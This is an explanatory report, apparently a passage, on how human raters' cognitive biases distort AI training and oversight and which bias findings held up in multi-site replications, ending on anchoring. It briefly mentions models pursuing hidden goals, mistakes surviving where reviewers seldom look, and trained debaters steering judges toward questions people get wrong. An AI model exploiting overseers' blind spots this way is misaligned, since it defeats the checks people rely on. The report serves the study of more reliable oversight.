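# Which cognitive bias findings are robust enough to guide the design of AI oversight

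## How human judgments steer AI training and oversight

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict text. This makes them fluent but does little to teach them which answers people prefer, so developers then train them using human judgments. Once a system is in use, people also check its answers, approve its actions and decide whether its successor is safe to release. All of this is oversight, which covers any process in which a person, or a model the developer trusts, checks, rates or approves what an AI system does.

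The people whose judgments steer AI training and oversight have cognitive biases. A cognitive bias shifts judgments away from a stated standard in the same direction each time, unlike ordinary mistakes, which scatter in every direction. How much a bias harms an AI system depends on where the biased judgment enters training or oversight and how the developer uses it.

### Where people judge AI systems

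The best-known way human judgments steer AI is through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares AI outputs, reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common five-point scale, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties, but even they reduced each rating to a win or loss before training on it. An answer can win even when both are wrong. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with data delivered over roughly six weeks. Ordinary users also supply comparisons when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which they like. AI judges, language models that stand in for human raters, now produce part of the data, and Lambert notes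 that the balance between human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

Most of the human judgments come from paid workers, often contractors, in managed production systems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concludes from this that a rater's label is "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality.

Side-by-side comparison stops working well when the AI system knows more than the rater. For example, someone reading a long program may be unable to tell whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge reliably evaluate a more capable system. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers, a person reads the transcript and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. Other methods give the rater an AI assistant. In either case, a human still makes the final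 judgment, so human bias can still affect it.

People also monitor AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by writing code, running commands or using websites. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), predicts that automated filters will screen agents' activity first and that a person will confirm any costly step taken after an alarm. That person may be reviewing code they have never seen, in a stream of activity where almost everything is fine.

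Human judgment also shapes the decision to release a model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden goal. At the early stages of automation that the paper describes, people put this estimate together from experiments, sometimes only implicitly, through surveys of research staff. They have to judge for themselves how far a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in the world, and how much weight to give ten reassuring experiments that all rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues count researchers' shared biases among the reasons why separate pieces of evidence can be wrong together.

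These settings differ in how many judgments they combine. A training run pools many thousands of small choices, which can cancel out some errors. An approval or a release may depend on a single decision by one person or a small group, leaving little chance for errors to cancel out.

### Bias findings as premises

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is an early example of a safety proposal that draws on the psychology of bias. Irving and Askell started from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers must ask people many questions and train a system on the answers. Those answers carry the respondents' biases, and different ways of asking will bring out different biases. Irving and Askell therefore called for experiments on people. Because the AI of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, they suggested running debates with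 humans in every role.

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier of the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to correct the bias when a debater points it out could give unbiased verdicts. A judge with strong confirmation bias, the habit of welcoming evidence for what one already believes, would reward debaters for supporting those beliefs. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they called the threshold an intuition and said nobody knew which side of it people fall on. They also drew design ideas from the bias literature, such as stating probabilities as frequencies, which might make judges less prone to known errors.

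Recent texts state the premise with more confidence. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, names three distortions that "contaminate the human feedback used to train production AI systems": irrelevant alternatives that shift choices, anchoring (the pull of an estimate towards a number or suggestion seen beforehand), and stopping at the first acceptable option. This is a reasonable extrapolation, since the works cited for it are general reviews of research on judgment, which the proposal says researchers have rarely applied to the rating of open-ended text. A longer paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *AI alignment is a human problem*, puts biased and context-sensitive judgment first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, likewise warns that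 evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight.

None of this shows which bias a designer should spend money on. Gautam and Srinath (2024) mention a count of more than 180 cognitive biases in *Blind Spots and Biases*, a paper about the people who label text for AI training. They warn that instructions may "prime" workers and that the timing of information may anchor them, and they treat both risks as equally well founded. Designers cannot guard a pipeline against every bias in that count, and some of them may not exist.

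### From comparisons to a reward model

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which predicts how well the answer would do with raters. The usual recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the chance that a rater prefers A is

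1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from raters' choices. A program starts with arbitrary rewards, calculates how probable they make those choices, and adjusts the rewards to make the choices as probable as possible. If many people have judged a single pair of answers, A and B, then A's fitted reward exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. Only differences between rewards matter, because adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a real system, a neural network produces the rewards, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

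If A is truly better by 0.5, raters should pick it 62% of the time, and fitting the formula to that share recovers the 0.5. But suppose every rater also favors some feature of B, perhaps its length, by 0.8 on the same scale. A's apparent lead is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so A wins only 43% of the comparisons and the fitted rewards rank B higher.

Hiring more raters does not help if they share a bias. A majority of 101 unbiased raters would choose A about 99 times in 100. A majority of 101 biased raters would choose A about 7 times in 100, so the panel would be wrong more often than a single biased rater, who chooses A 43% of the time. Irving and Askell made the same point using Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result showing that majority voting makes weakly good judgments strong and weakly bad judgments worse.

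If the same 0.8 bias instead favours whichever answer raters see first, and the developer randomises the order, A wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. On average A wins 61%, close to the 62% it would win without the bias. The reward model scores each answer without information about its position, so it can't learn the position effect, which only weakens the signal slightly. The arithmetic is the same if the bias concerns a feature of B that half the raters like and the other half dislike equally.

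| What the raters do | A wins | Fitted lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without bias | 62% | +0.50 |
| Record a random tenth of their choices backwards | 60% | +0.40 |
| Favour whichever answer comes first by 0.8, in random order | 61% | +0.43 |
| Split evenly between liking and disliking a feature of B by 0.8 | 61% | +0.43 |
| All favour a feature of B by 0.8 | 43% | −0.30 |

A bias damages training most when raters share it and it depends on a feature of the output. Developers often collect only one judgment per pair of answers and rely on the network to learn what thousands of these judgments have in common. If raters share a preference for longer answers, the network learns it and applies it to every new answer, and reinforcement learning then produces longer answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent wrong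 ones, both of which depend on features of the output, among the common errors in such data.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how training a system on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

Random labeling errors also weaken reward models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after swapping winner and loser in a growing share of them. With 10% swapped at random, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to catch. The average gap between the rewards of good and bad answers shrank much faster, halving once about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were closest calls nearly destroyed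 the signal, while swapping the 30% that were clearest left it largely intact. This suggests that bias will not simply average out, because a bias worth 0.8 can overturn only comparisons in which the true difference is smaller than 0.8, and errors in close comparisons do the most damage.

Debate has a version of the same problem. An AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), treats the human judge as someone a protocol can question many times. Asking often enough will correct for random errors, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, the protocol has to reach its conclusion through other questions. The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human on a small fraction of questions, so that the claim stands only if the case for it survives some human error. It acknowledges that it is hard to define the set of questions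 this fraction refers to. Trained debaters may steer towards odd questions on which people are wrong far more often than usual.

The table's lesson applies less strongly to approvals and release decisions. A person who approves one action has no randomised second look to cancel the effect of what they saw first, and a quirk that only one reviewer has can still let a bad action through.

### Whether raters have preferences to report

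The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each rater has a preference and reports it with some noise. Survey researchers have doubted since the 1960s that this holds for people's answers in general. Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, barely correlated, as if many of them had no opinion and answered to be polite. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

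In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets in which people score AI conversations or judge how harmful a prompt is, on scales that run to 100. In the first, PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one rater had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%). One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, PluriHarms, they compared scores for requests that meant the same thing in different words. About 17% of those scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

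On the equivalent requests, though, 71% of the scores stayed within 15 points of each other, so most raters had a stable view to report most of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 exact repeats in PRISM as non-attitudes, but they had picked those 44 because the scores disagreed, so the proportion can't be generalized to all ratings. Findings about scores on a 100-point scale also don't transfer neatly to training, where developers mostly use comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes the more direct task.

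Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If this holds up, inconsistent raters make the pooled verdict more lenient, and collecting more ratings from the same kind of people will not correct the bias. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters yields a better reward model.

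Wu tested comparisons directly with a choice-blindness experiment. Fifty people recruited online chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants noticed 9% of the time, and many praised specific merits of the answer they had rejected. This is good evidence that people hold these preferences weakly and that their written reasons deserve little trust, but weaker evidence that the choices themselves are unreliable. Real pipelines don't swap the answers, they record the original choice, and some of the explanations in the experiment still matched the answer the person had chosen. The repeated ratings in PRISM test stability more directly than Wu's swaps do.

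### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

If some comparisons are worse than others, a developer might count them for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a parameter β that multiplies the difference in rewards inside the formula:

1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

With β at 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and with β near 0, choices are nearly random and carry almost no information. Developers normally use one β for a whole dataset. This cannot correct a bias that raters share, because a constant β scales all the gaps between reward estimates equally and does not change their ranking.

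Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as that probability passes a threshold. The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so when a rater avoids the biased answer to a trick question, the comparison keeps nearly full weight.

In the worked example, halving β for votes that went to B, while leaving it at 1 for votes that went to A, gives A a fitted lead of 0.49, close to the true 0.5. But if the raters had no bias, the same halving would inflate A's lead from 0.5 to nearly 1.4. The correction therefore depends on the detector's accuracy, and using one detector for every comparison means that its errors are shared across them.

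Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They paired a sound answer with a biased one for each question and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A small open model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training on these labels, about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. These differences are large, but the labels were simulated rather than collected from human raters, and every pair contained a known right answer, which ordinary preference data seldom does. The benefit also closely tracked the detector's accuracy. Compared with the fixed β, the adjusted β raised the model's accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most for the four on which the detector did little better than guessing.

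Another objection is moral, because a language model is overruling what people said they wanted. Horter and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the model overrules people only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that they choose less rationally. That reply holds for a bias only if other laboratories get the same result when they repeat the experiments behind it.

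## How multi-site replications separate robust effects from fragile ones

Social scientists have now repeated several hundred published studies, and about half of the findings did not replicate, including some well-known biases. Other well-known biases replicated easily. A designer who relies on the wrong findings can waste money guarding against a bias that raters do not have, and correcting for it adds a new error to the data.

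### How a published finding can be false or inflated

Suppose a cue shifts people's ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A laboratory tests the cue on 40 people, half of whom see it. In a group this small, chance typically moves the measured difference by about a third of a standard deviation. Journals prefer statistically significant results, meaning differences so large that they would turn up less than 5% of the time if the cue did nothing. In this study, the measured difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. Roughly one laboratory in ten running the study would find a difference that large, which is more than three times the true effect. If the other nine don't publish their results, readers see only the inflated one.

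The same preference for positive results, called publication bias, also lets effects that do not exist into the literature. If the cue does nothing, one laboratory in twenty will still get a significant result, and half of those results will be in the direction the researchers predicted. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) collected all the claims they could identify in 200 papers, 3,066 in total, and estimated that 89.6% were statistically significant. Researchers who published everything they tried would be unlikely to get significant results that often.

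Flexible analysis increases the risk of false positives. An experiment that varies three things at once, with two settings each, offers seven effects to test. If none of them is real, the chance that at least one comes out significant is still about 30%, as Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) point out in *Many Labs 2*, the report of a large replication project. They also describe how researchers who cannot replicate their own effect often look for a group of people or a setting in which it still appears. This search raises the odds of a false positive, but a positive result seems to explain the earlier failure.

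Honest analysts can reach different results from the same data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect size; the analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, no clear conclusion 24%, and the opposite conclusion 2%.

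### What many laboratories can do that one cannot

In a multi-site replication, the organisers pick a published experiment, ask the original researchers for their materials, write a single protocol, and fix the statistical analysis in advance. Each laboratory runs the protocol on its own participants, and the organisers pool the data from every site.

Pooling data across sites addresses the problem of small samples. With 40 people, the margin of error around a measured difference is about ±0.6 standard deviations. With 6,000, it is about ±0.05, so a pooled result near zero rules out any effect big enough to worry about, at least under that procedure. Selective publication has little influence because every site's data are included whatever the result. Fixing the analysis in advance removes most, but not all, of the flexibility in how the data are analysed. In the first Many Labs project,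 some answers had such erratic distributions that the organisers had to revise their plans, and they listed the changes.

A single very large laboratory could achieve the same precision, but organisers need many sites to find out whether the effect depends on where the experiment takes place and who takes part.

### Reading an effect size

Replication projects usually report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A d of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. These labels mean little on their own, but d also gives the chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, that chance is

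Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. The √2 is there because the gap between two randomly chosen people varies more than one person's score does. With no effect, the chance is 50%.

The right-hand column below imagines raters who score answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Cohen's d | Chance that the higher group's member scores higher | Shift in the average rating |
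|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 54% | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 56% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 64% | 10 points |
| 0.6 | 66% | 12 points |
| 0.8 | 71% | 16 points |
| 2.0 | 92% | 40 points |

A shift of 3 points would rarely change one person's decision about one answer. It can still matter in training if raters share it.

The value of d also depends on how strong the manipulation is. Showing participants an absurdly high number will produce a larger d than showing them a slightly high one, so a d from a laboratory does not predict the size of the effect in a rating task where the influence is weaker.

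### The two Many Labs projects

In Many Labs 1, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). Nine of the samples took part online and the rest in a laboratory, and 11 came from outside the United States. Everyone completed the same short studies in a web browser, mostly in random order. The organisers chose effects that were quick to test and simple in design, and included both findings known to be solid and little-tested ones.

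Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently. An eleventh, that imagining a friendly meeting with a member of another group reduces prejudice, replicated only weakly. Its pooled d was 0.13, compared with 0.86 in the original study, and it reached significance in the predicted direction in four of the 36 samples. The other two, which failed to replicate, were both social priming effects, in which incidental cues supposedly influence later attitudes. Anchoring was considerably stronger than in the original study, although the two designs differed.

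Many Labs 2 was larger, and its results were less favourable. The organisers chose 28 effects from more than 100 nominations and sent the protocols to peer reviewers before collecting data. They split the effects into two sets, each taking about half an hour, so roughly half of the 125 samples tested each effect. The samples included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated by the usual standard, a significant result in the original direction. The median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. In terms of the table above, that is a drop from 66% against 34% to 54% against 46%.

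The count of 15 successes is generous because, with some 7,000 people per effect, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Klein and colleagues calculated that if each replication had found the same effect size with only as many participants as the original study, 11 of the 27 effects they could check this way would have counted as successes. One effect that replicated beyond reasonable doubt had a d of 0.12, and a researcher would need about 2,200 participants to have a good chance of detecting it again. Designers therefore need to know how large an effect is as well as whether it replicated.

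### Why the effect matters more than the sample

Both projects were designed to find out why results differ from place to place. When a replication fails, defenders of the original finding often suggest that the participants or the setting were wrong for it. If that were usually the reason, effect sizes would vary a great deal between sites.

Effect sizes varied surprisingly little between samples. The intraclass correlation measures roughly what share of the variation in effect sizes goes with a particular grouping. In Many Labs 1, grouping the results by effect accounted for about 75% of the variation, and grouping them by sample accounted for about 0.5%. In Many Labs 2, the figures were about 78% and 0.4%. To predict the size of a result, it therefore helps to know which effect was tested, but knowing which laboratory ran the experiment adds almost nothing.

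That comparison could miss a laboratory whose participants are unusually prone to one bias and unusually resistant to another, because the two would cancel out in its average. The organisers therefore also measured heterogeneity, the variation in an effect across sites beyond what sampling error would produce. One measure of it is τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effect across sites. If an effect averages 0.60 and τ is 0.10, about 95% of sites have a true effect between 0.4 and 0.8, so the bias has the same direction at every site. If the average is 0.05 with the same τ, the direction varies from site to site. In Many Labs 2, τ was near zero for 19 of the 28 effects and above 0.20 for only one. Most of the clear heterogeneity occurred among large effects, which differed in strength but rarely in direction. With few exceptions, effects that averaged zero were close to zero at every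 site.

Predictions about who would show an effect also did badly. For 12 of the 28 effects, the original researchers or other experts had named conditions that might be necessary. The data supported the prediction for one effect and partly supported it for two.

The Many Labs replications give some reason to expect that findings from psychology students also apply to paid raters. Many Labs 1 included 1,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and whether people took part online or in a laboratory had little systematic influence on the results. Many Labs 2 found a reliable difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and other countries for only three effects.

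Consistent results across sites are much better evidence that an effect holds for different people than that it holds for different tasks, because every site uses identical materials. For the same reason, McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that the heterogeneity in such projects is a lower bound. They measure heterogeneity as I², the proportion of the variation in observed effects that sampling error does not explain. Across the 14 results in Many Labs 1 that differed from zero (counting its four anchoring questions separately), I² averaged 40%. In ordinary reviews that combine studies with different procedures, the median is above 70%. Even when McShane and colleagues treated the Mechanical Turk workers as seven separate samples, one for each day of testing, some variation remained for nine of the 14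 results.

McShane and colleagues seem right about this, which limits what a designer can conclude. The Many Labs projects varied the people but kept the task the same, and a contractor who compares long answers for hours is doing a different task from a student who answers one question about an imaginary disease. A bias that replicated across sites probably exists in raters too, but measuring how strongly it affects their ratings requires experiments on rating.

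### Programmes that repeat each finding once

Other projects cover more studies but test each one less thoroughly. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. McShane and colleagues report that 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and that the replication effects were half as large on average. The group repeated each study only once, so a failed replication could mean that the original finding was false, that the replication missed a real effect by chance, or that the effect differed between the two settings.

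The most recent large programme is SCORE, which was funded by the American defence research agency DARPA and published its main results in April 2026. Tyner and colleagues report replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in journals ranging from economics to psychology. By the usual standard, 49% of the papers replicated, both overall and in psychology alone. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which for two equal groups is a fall in d from about 0.5 to 0.2. Tyner and colleagues also applied a dozen other definitions of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%.

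| Project | Findings repeated | Samples per finding | Replicated | Size of the repeated effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 | 13 | 36 | 10, and one weakly | Some larger than the originals, some far smaller |
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 | 1 | 36% | About half the original |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 | About 60 | 15 | Median d of 0.15, originally 0.60 |
| Tyner and colleagues | 274 claims in 164 papers | Mostly 1 | 49% of papers | Median correlation of 0.10, originally 0.25 |

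A designer relying on only an original study should expect the true effect to be half the published size or less, and allow for a fair chance that there is no effect.

### Objections to multi-site replication

The organisers chose a varied set of effects, not a random sample, from experiments that were short and could run in a browser. McShane and colleagues attribute the difference between the high success rate of Many Labs 1 and the frequent failures in another series of multi-site replications to the choice of effects. Klein and colleagues accept that their 50% replication rate is not a precise estimate for psychology as a whole. This objection weakens claims about a general failure rate, but not the verdict on a particular effect, which is what a designer needs. Tyner and colleagues started from a random sample of papers, though they could attempt only the feasible ones, and also found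 a rate near one half.

A more serious complaint is that each project tests only one version of an effect. Monin and Oppenheimer raised this complaint about their own finding in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*. People think a man has been rolling dice for longer if they imagine walking in as he rolls three sixes than if they imagine him rolling two sixes and a three. The effect replicated very well in Many Labs 1, where it was significant in 30 of the 36 samples. Monin and Oppenheimer were more impressed by their earlier study, which tested 16 different situations in one laboratory and found the effect overall, though not in every situation. They counted nine other effects in Many Labs 1 that rested on a single scenario or set of materials.

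Identical materials may also mean different things to different people. In a commentary published alongside the results, Schwarz and Strack objected that the organisers had reused an answer scale based on German television habits in 1983, which might no longer seem high or low in 2013. The organisers replied that the effect was almost exactly its original size, so the mismatch can't have mattered much in that case. They accepted the general point and agreed that they had tested "just a single operationalization" of each effect.

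This concession matters for AI oversight because raters see thousands of different prompts, and a bias that appears with one scenario at 36 sites may be weak or absent with most of those prompts. Experiments that vary the material, even at a single site, test whether a bias holds across scenarios, which the Many Labs design does not.

Critics also suspect that participants in these projects pay less attention because they click through a dozen unrelated tasks in one sitting. If fatigue were hiding real effects, tasks near the start should show stronger results than tasks near the end. Klein and colleagues found little sign of this across 51 effects in three Many Labs projects. Participants who showed no trace of some effects also showed very large ones on other tasks in the same session, and general inattention would have weakened both. Subtle cues may still need more attention than blunt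 ones. Many Labs 1 included an attention check that might have helped settle this, but the organisers left it out of their analysis.

Later replications have screened participants more strictly. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), repeated 26 experiments on Mechanical Turk, with an average of 1,018 participants each. They turned away people with suspicious internet addresses and, in nearly every experiment, anyone who failed an attention question. To choose the 26, they had 162 social scientists bet on which of 41 published experiments would replicate, then took the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two at random. Because they chose mostly extremes, the set is unsuitable for estimating how reliable online experiments are in general. Studies with strict screening may also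 misjudge how a working pool of raters behaves, because some raters are tired or careless.

Replicating an effect also doesn't establish why it occurs. Tyner and colleagues note that an original study and its replications can share a flaw and so produce the same misleading result every time. A design measure that relies on a particular mechanism, such as a warning meant to make raters think harder, needs its own test even when the bias itself is not in dispute.

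### Four questions to ask of a bias

Before spending money on a bias, a designer needs answers to four questions.

1. **Does it replicate across sites?** The best evidence is a pooled result from many laboratories that followed one protocol, with the effect pointing the same way at nearly all of them.
2. **How large is it?** The estimate should come from the replications, because original studies tend to exaggerate.
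3. **Does it appear in oversight tasks?** This takes experiments in which people rate AI answers, judge debates, approve agents' actions or assess risks, or at least do work that closely resembles these.
4. **Is it a shared bias that the design does not already cancel?** Random ordering, for example, cancels most of a preference for the first answer but none of a preference for longer ones.

A bias can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A modest effect that the pipeline leaves in place can do more damage than a large, universal one that the pipeline cancels. Whether raters share the bias matters less when one person approves an action alone.

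Some of the biases most relevant to AI have never had a multi-site test. None of the 41 effects in Many Labs 1 and 2 concerns automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output while giving too little weight to evidence against it, or the tendency to miss a rare failure in a long run of harmless cases. Both projects favoured tasks that take a few minutes, which cannot reproduce hours of monitoring. The lack of multi-site tests is not evidence against these biases, but the case for them has to come from other sources, such as experiments in aviation, medicine and security screening. Replication cut the median effect in Many Labs 2 to a quarter of its original size, and the published sizes of these biases have not had that correction.

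Expert forecasts can help a little in the meantime. When researchers bet on the outcomes of Many Labs 2, the market price of an effect had a correlation of about 0.76 with whether it replicated. The Center for Open Science reports that in SCORE, the two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, while none of the three automated systems consistently predicted which claims would replicate.

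## Anchoring on a first number or suggestion

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on an estimate. In the classic test, people compare a quantity with a given number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. Jacowitz and Kahneman did this with students in 1995, using 15 quantities, including the length of the Mississippi. Students who saw no anchor gave a median estimate of 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among students first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those asked the same question about 2,000 miles. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor improved the estimates.

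People who oversee AI often see a suggestion before they judge. An interface may show a rater an AI judge's score, a label a model has already filled in, or a draft verdict to approve. As in the Mississippi example, the suggestion can help or harm, depending on how good it is.

### Competing explanations

Tversky and Kahneman, who introduced the idea in 1974, proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust towards a plausible value and stop too early. Someone who thinks Mount Everest is between 20,000 and 35,000 feet high would stop near 20,000 when adjusting upwards and near 35,000 when adjusting downwards. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested a formal version of this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) and could not confirm it in four studies with 898 people. Anchoring disappeared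 in two of the studies, which replaced the usual answer format with a visual scale or a choice between two options. They recommend discarding the current version of the model but still expect another adjustment model to succeed.

A rival theory is that the comparison makes people recall facts that fit the anchor. Someone who considers whether Everest is 45,000 feet high thinks of thin air and climbers with oxygen tanks, and those thoughts push the estimate up. This theory has problems too, since Harris and colleagues (2019) could not replicate one of its key results. A third possibility is that people treat the anchor as information, because they assume whoever asked the question chose the number for a reason.

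The theories suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, more time should help. If they recall one-sided facts, listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong could help. If they treat the anchor as information, the interface could show them where it came from. Researchers haven't settled on one theory, so a designer can't choose a remedy on theory alone. Warning raters about anchoring looks unpromising, because forewarning made no difference to the effect in a 2022 replication by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues.

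### Four questions at 36 sites

Klein and colleagues included four of the questions from 1995 in Many Labs 1, and between 5,284 and 5,627 people answered each one. The anchoring effect was significant in the expected direction for every question in all 36 samples.

| Quantity | What the low group read | What the high group read | Average estimates | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | More than 100 | Fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 2.42 |
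| Height of Mount Everest | More than 2,000 feet | Less than 45,500 feet | 11,800 and 34,500 feet | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | More than 200,000 | Fewer than 5 million | 1.03 and 3.00 million | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York | More than 1,500 miles | Less than 6,000 miles | 2,850 and 3,990 miles | 1.17 |

With a d of 2.42, a random member of the high group gives a larger estimate than a random member of the low group about 96% of the time. For the smallest effect in the table, the chance is still 80%. The effect went in the same direction in every sample, but its strength varied considerably, perhaps because people in some places knew more about Chicago or Everest than people in others.

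The original study's d of 0.93 makes the replication look far stronger than it was. Klein and colleagues had to derive that figure from an average correlation across all 15 questions in a study with a different design. The replication produced smaller shifts when measured in ordinary units. In 1995, the median estimates of daily births were 1,000 after the low anchor and 40,000 after the high one, a wider gap than the one in the table. A smaller gap can still give a larger d if people's answers vary less.

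Many Labs 1 also changed the procedure. Students in 1995 had to say whether the quantity was above or below the anchor. The replication instead gave people a true statement, for example that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet. Someone who knows little about mountains should use that statement. People rarely describe a very high mountain that way, so a reader could sensibly infer that Everest is not enormous. Part of the shift may therefore be a reasonable inference from a misleadingly loose hint.

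The pattern across the four questions fits this reading. The shift was largest for births, which few people know anything about, and smallest for a distance that many Americans can roughly guess. But theories of adjustment and recall predict the same pattern, since uncertain people find a wider range of answers plausible, so the experiment can't separate error from inference. For a designer who wants an independent rating, it makes little difference whether the rater used the number by mistake or on purpose.

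### Numbers that are merely present

In the experiments above, somebody offered the number as relevant to the question. Critcher and Gilovich claimed in 2008 that a number can also act as an anchor just by being in view. They described a new phone called either the P97 or the P17 and asked people what share of its sales would come from a particular market. People who read about the P97 gave higher estimates (d = 0.30).

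When Klein and colleagues repeated this study in Many Labs 2, the effect size was d = 0.04. With an effect that small, a random reader of the P97 description would give a higher estimate than a random reader of the P17 description about 51% of the time. Röseler and colleagues also failed twice to replicate a claim that numbers flashed too briefly to notice can act as anchors.

The evidence is mixed on whether people anchor on a plainly arbitrary number when they have to consider it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered much more. A similar Swedish study found the same, but two later experiments that generated the price by rolling dice in front of people found no effect. Those two experiments also asked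 about selling prices instead of buying prices, so the dice may not explain the difference.

Developers should therefore worry about numbers that an interface presents as possible answers, such as a suggested score. Removing item numbers, timestamps or version names from a rater's screen would waste money if the only aim is to prevent anchoring.

### Whether experts resist

Expertise does not make people immune to anchoring. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled experiments on legal decisions in a 2021 meta-analysis and found that numbers such as a prosecutor's demand pull sentences and damages towards them. Many experiments in this field use students or mock jurors, so the pooled result is weaker evidence about judges than about people in general. A prosecutor's demand may also contain real information about the case.

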